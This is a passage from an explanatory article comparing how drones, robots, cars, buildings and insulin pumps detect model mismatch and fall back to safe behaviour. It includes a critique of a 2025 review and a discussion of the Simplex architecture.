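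| Sensitivity up by half | 7 | 0.5 units | 5.5 |
| Sensor reads 2 too high | 9 | 1.5 units | 4.0 |
| Both | 9 | 1.5 units | 2.5 |

Doctors treat blood glucose below 3.9 mmol/L as low and below 3.0 as dangerous. Either change alone keeps the patient above 3.9, but the two together cause a dangerous fall.

An insulin pump can't remove insulin it has delivered, and a dose acts over several hours. The rule for a drone's tilt, that the strength of the correction times the delay must stay below 1.57, also applies roughly to the pump. A drone with a delay of 30 milliseconds can correct at up to 52 times the error per second, while a pump with a delay of one hour is limited to 1.57 times the error per hour. A controller that corrects faster than this keeps adding insulin before the earlier doses have taken effect.

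A finger-prick blood test can distinguish a sensor fault from a change in the patient. If its reading differs from the sensor's while glucose is steady, the sensor is at fault. If the readings match but glucose falls further than expected after a dose, the patient may have become more sensitive to insulin, or may have eaten less than was entered into the system. An extra test dose would help to distinguish these two explanations, but it could cause the harm that the controller should prevent. Engineers have thrown an uncontrolled quadrotor into the air to identify its dynamics, but with a patient they have to rely mostly on ordinary doses, closely supervised trials and simulated patients.

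Bulusu observes that medical devices tend to be designed to shut down early rather than risk a bad dose, even if that means more false alarms. An insulin pump can stay off only briefly, because many patients who use one make almost no insulin themselves and become seriously ill after some hours without it. The pump can pause to prevent low glucose, or return to a preset rate and alert the patient. Frequent false alarms also cause alarm fatigue.

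### Causes and fallbacks compared

| Machine | What changes | How fast | How to diagnose it | Time before harm | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Rotor thrust, wind, sensor errors | Milliseconds to months | Residuals, test signals | Often under a second | Simpler controller, then land |
| Walking robot | Ground, load, motor strength | One step to months | Commanded versus actual joint motion | About a second | Stop and crouch |
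| Car | Road friction, tyres | Metres of road to months | Slip near the limit of grip, shared maps | Seconds | Slow down and stop, or human driver |
| Building | Season, occupancy, heater output | Hours to years | Cooling and warming rates | Hours to days | Ordinary thermostat |
| Insulin pump | Insulin sensitivity, sensor bias | Hours to days | Blood test, response to normal doses | Minutes to hours | Brief pause or preset rate, with an alarm |

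Bulusu's 2025 review of drones, cars, industrial plants and medical devices finds similar causes of failure in all of them. Faults often start in a sensor or in the low-level software and show up as a physical failure elsewhere. Controllers assume that delays stay within certain limits, but few systems check this in operation. Robust control can mask a failing sensor until the fault has spread. Bulusu also states that mismatches between the model and the machine cause a large share of real failures, but gives no count of incidents. Some of the references are unreliable. For example, the review cites a 2003 paper on computer intrusion detection as the source of a vehicle safety controller. The patterns Bulusu describes are plausible, but the review doesn't show how common each cause is.

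Several fallbacks in the table resemble what Bulusu calls the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs the machine and a simple, verified one takes over if a command would break a safety limit. Bulusu warns that this design doesn't protect against false sensor data, because the simple controller may use the same data. For example, a thermostat connected to a drifting thermometer will hold the wrong temperature, just as a learned controller would.

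A fallback that uses fewer measurements avoids this weakness. REFLEX's recovery policy uses no position or velocity, and a preset insulin rate uses no glucose reading. But such a fallback is only safe if the rest of the system has not changed. The preset rate suits a patient whose sensor has drifted, but it may be too high for someone who has just been running.
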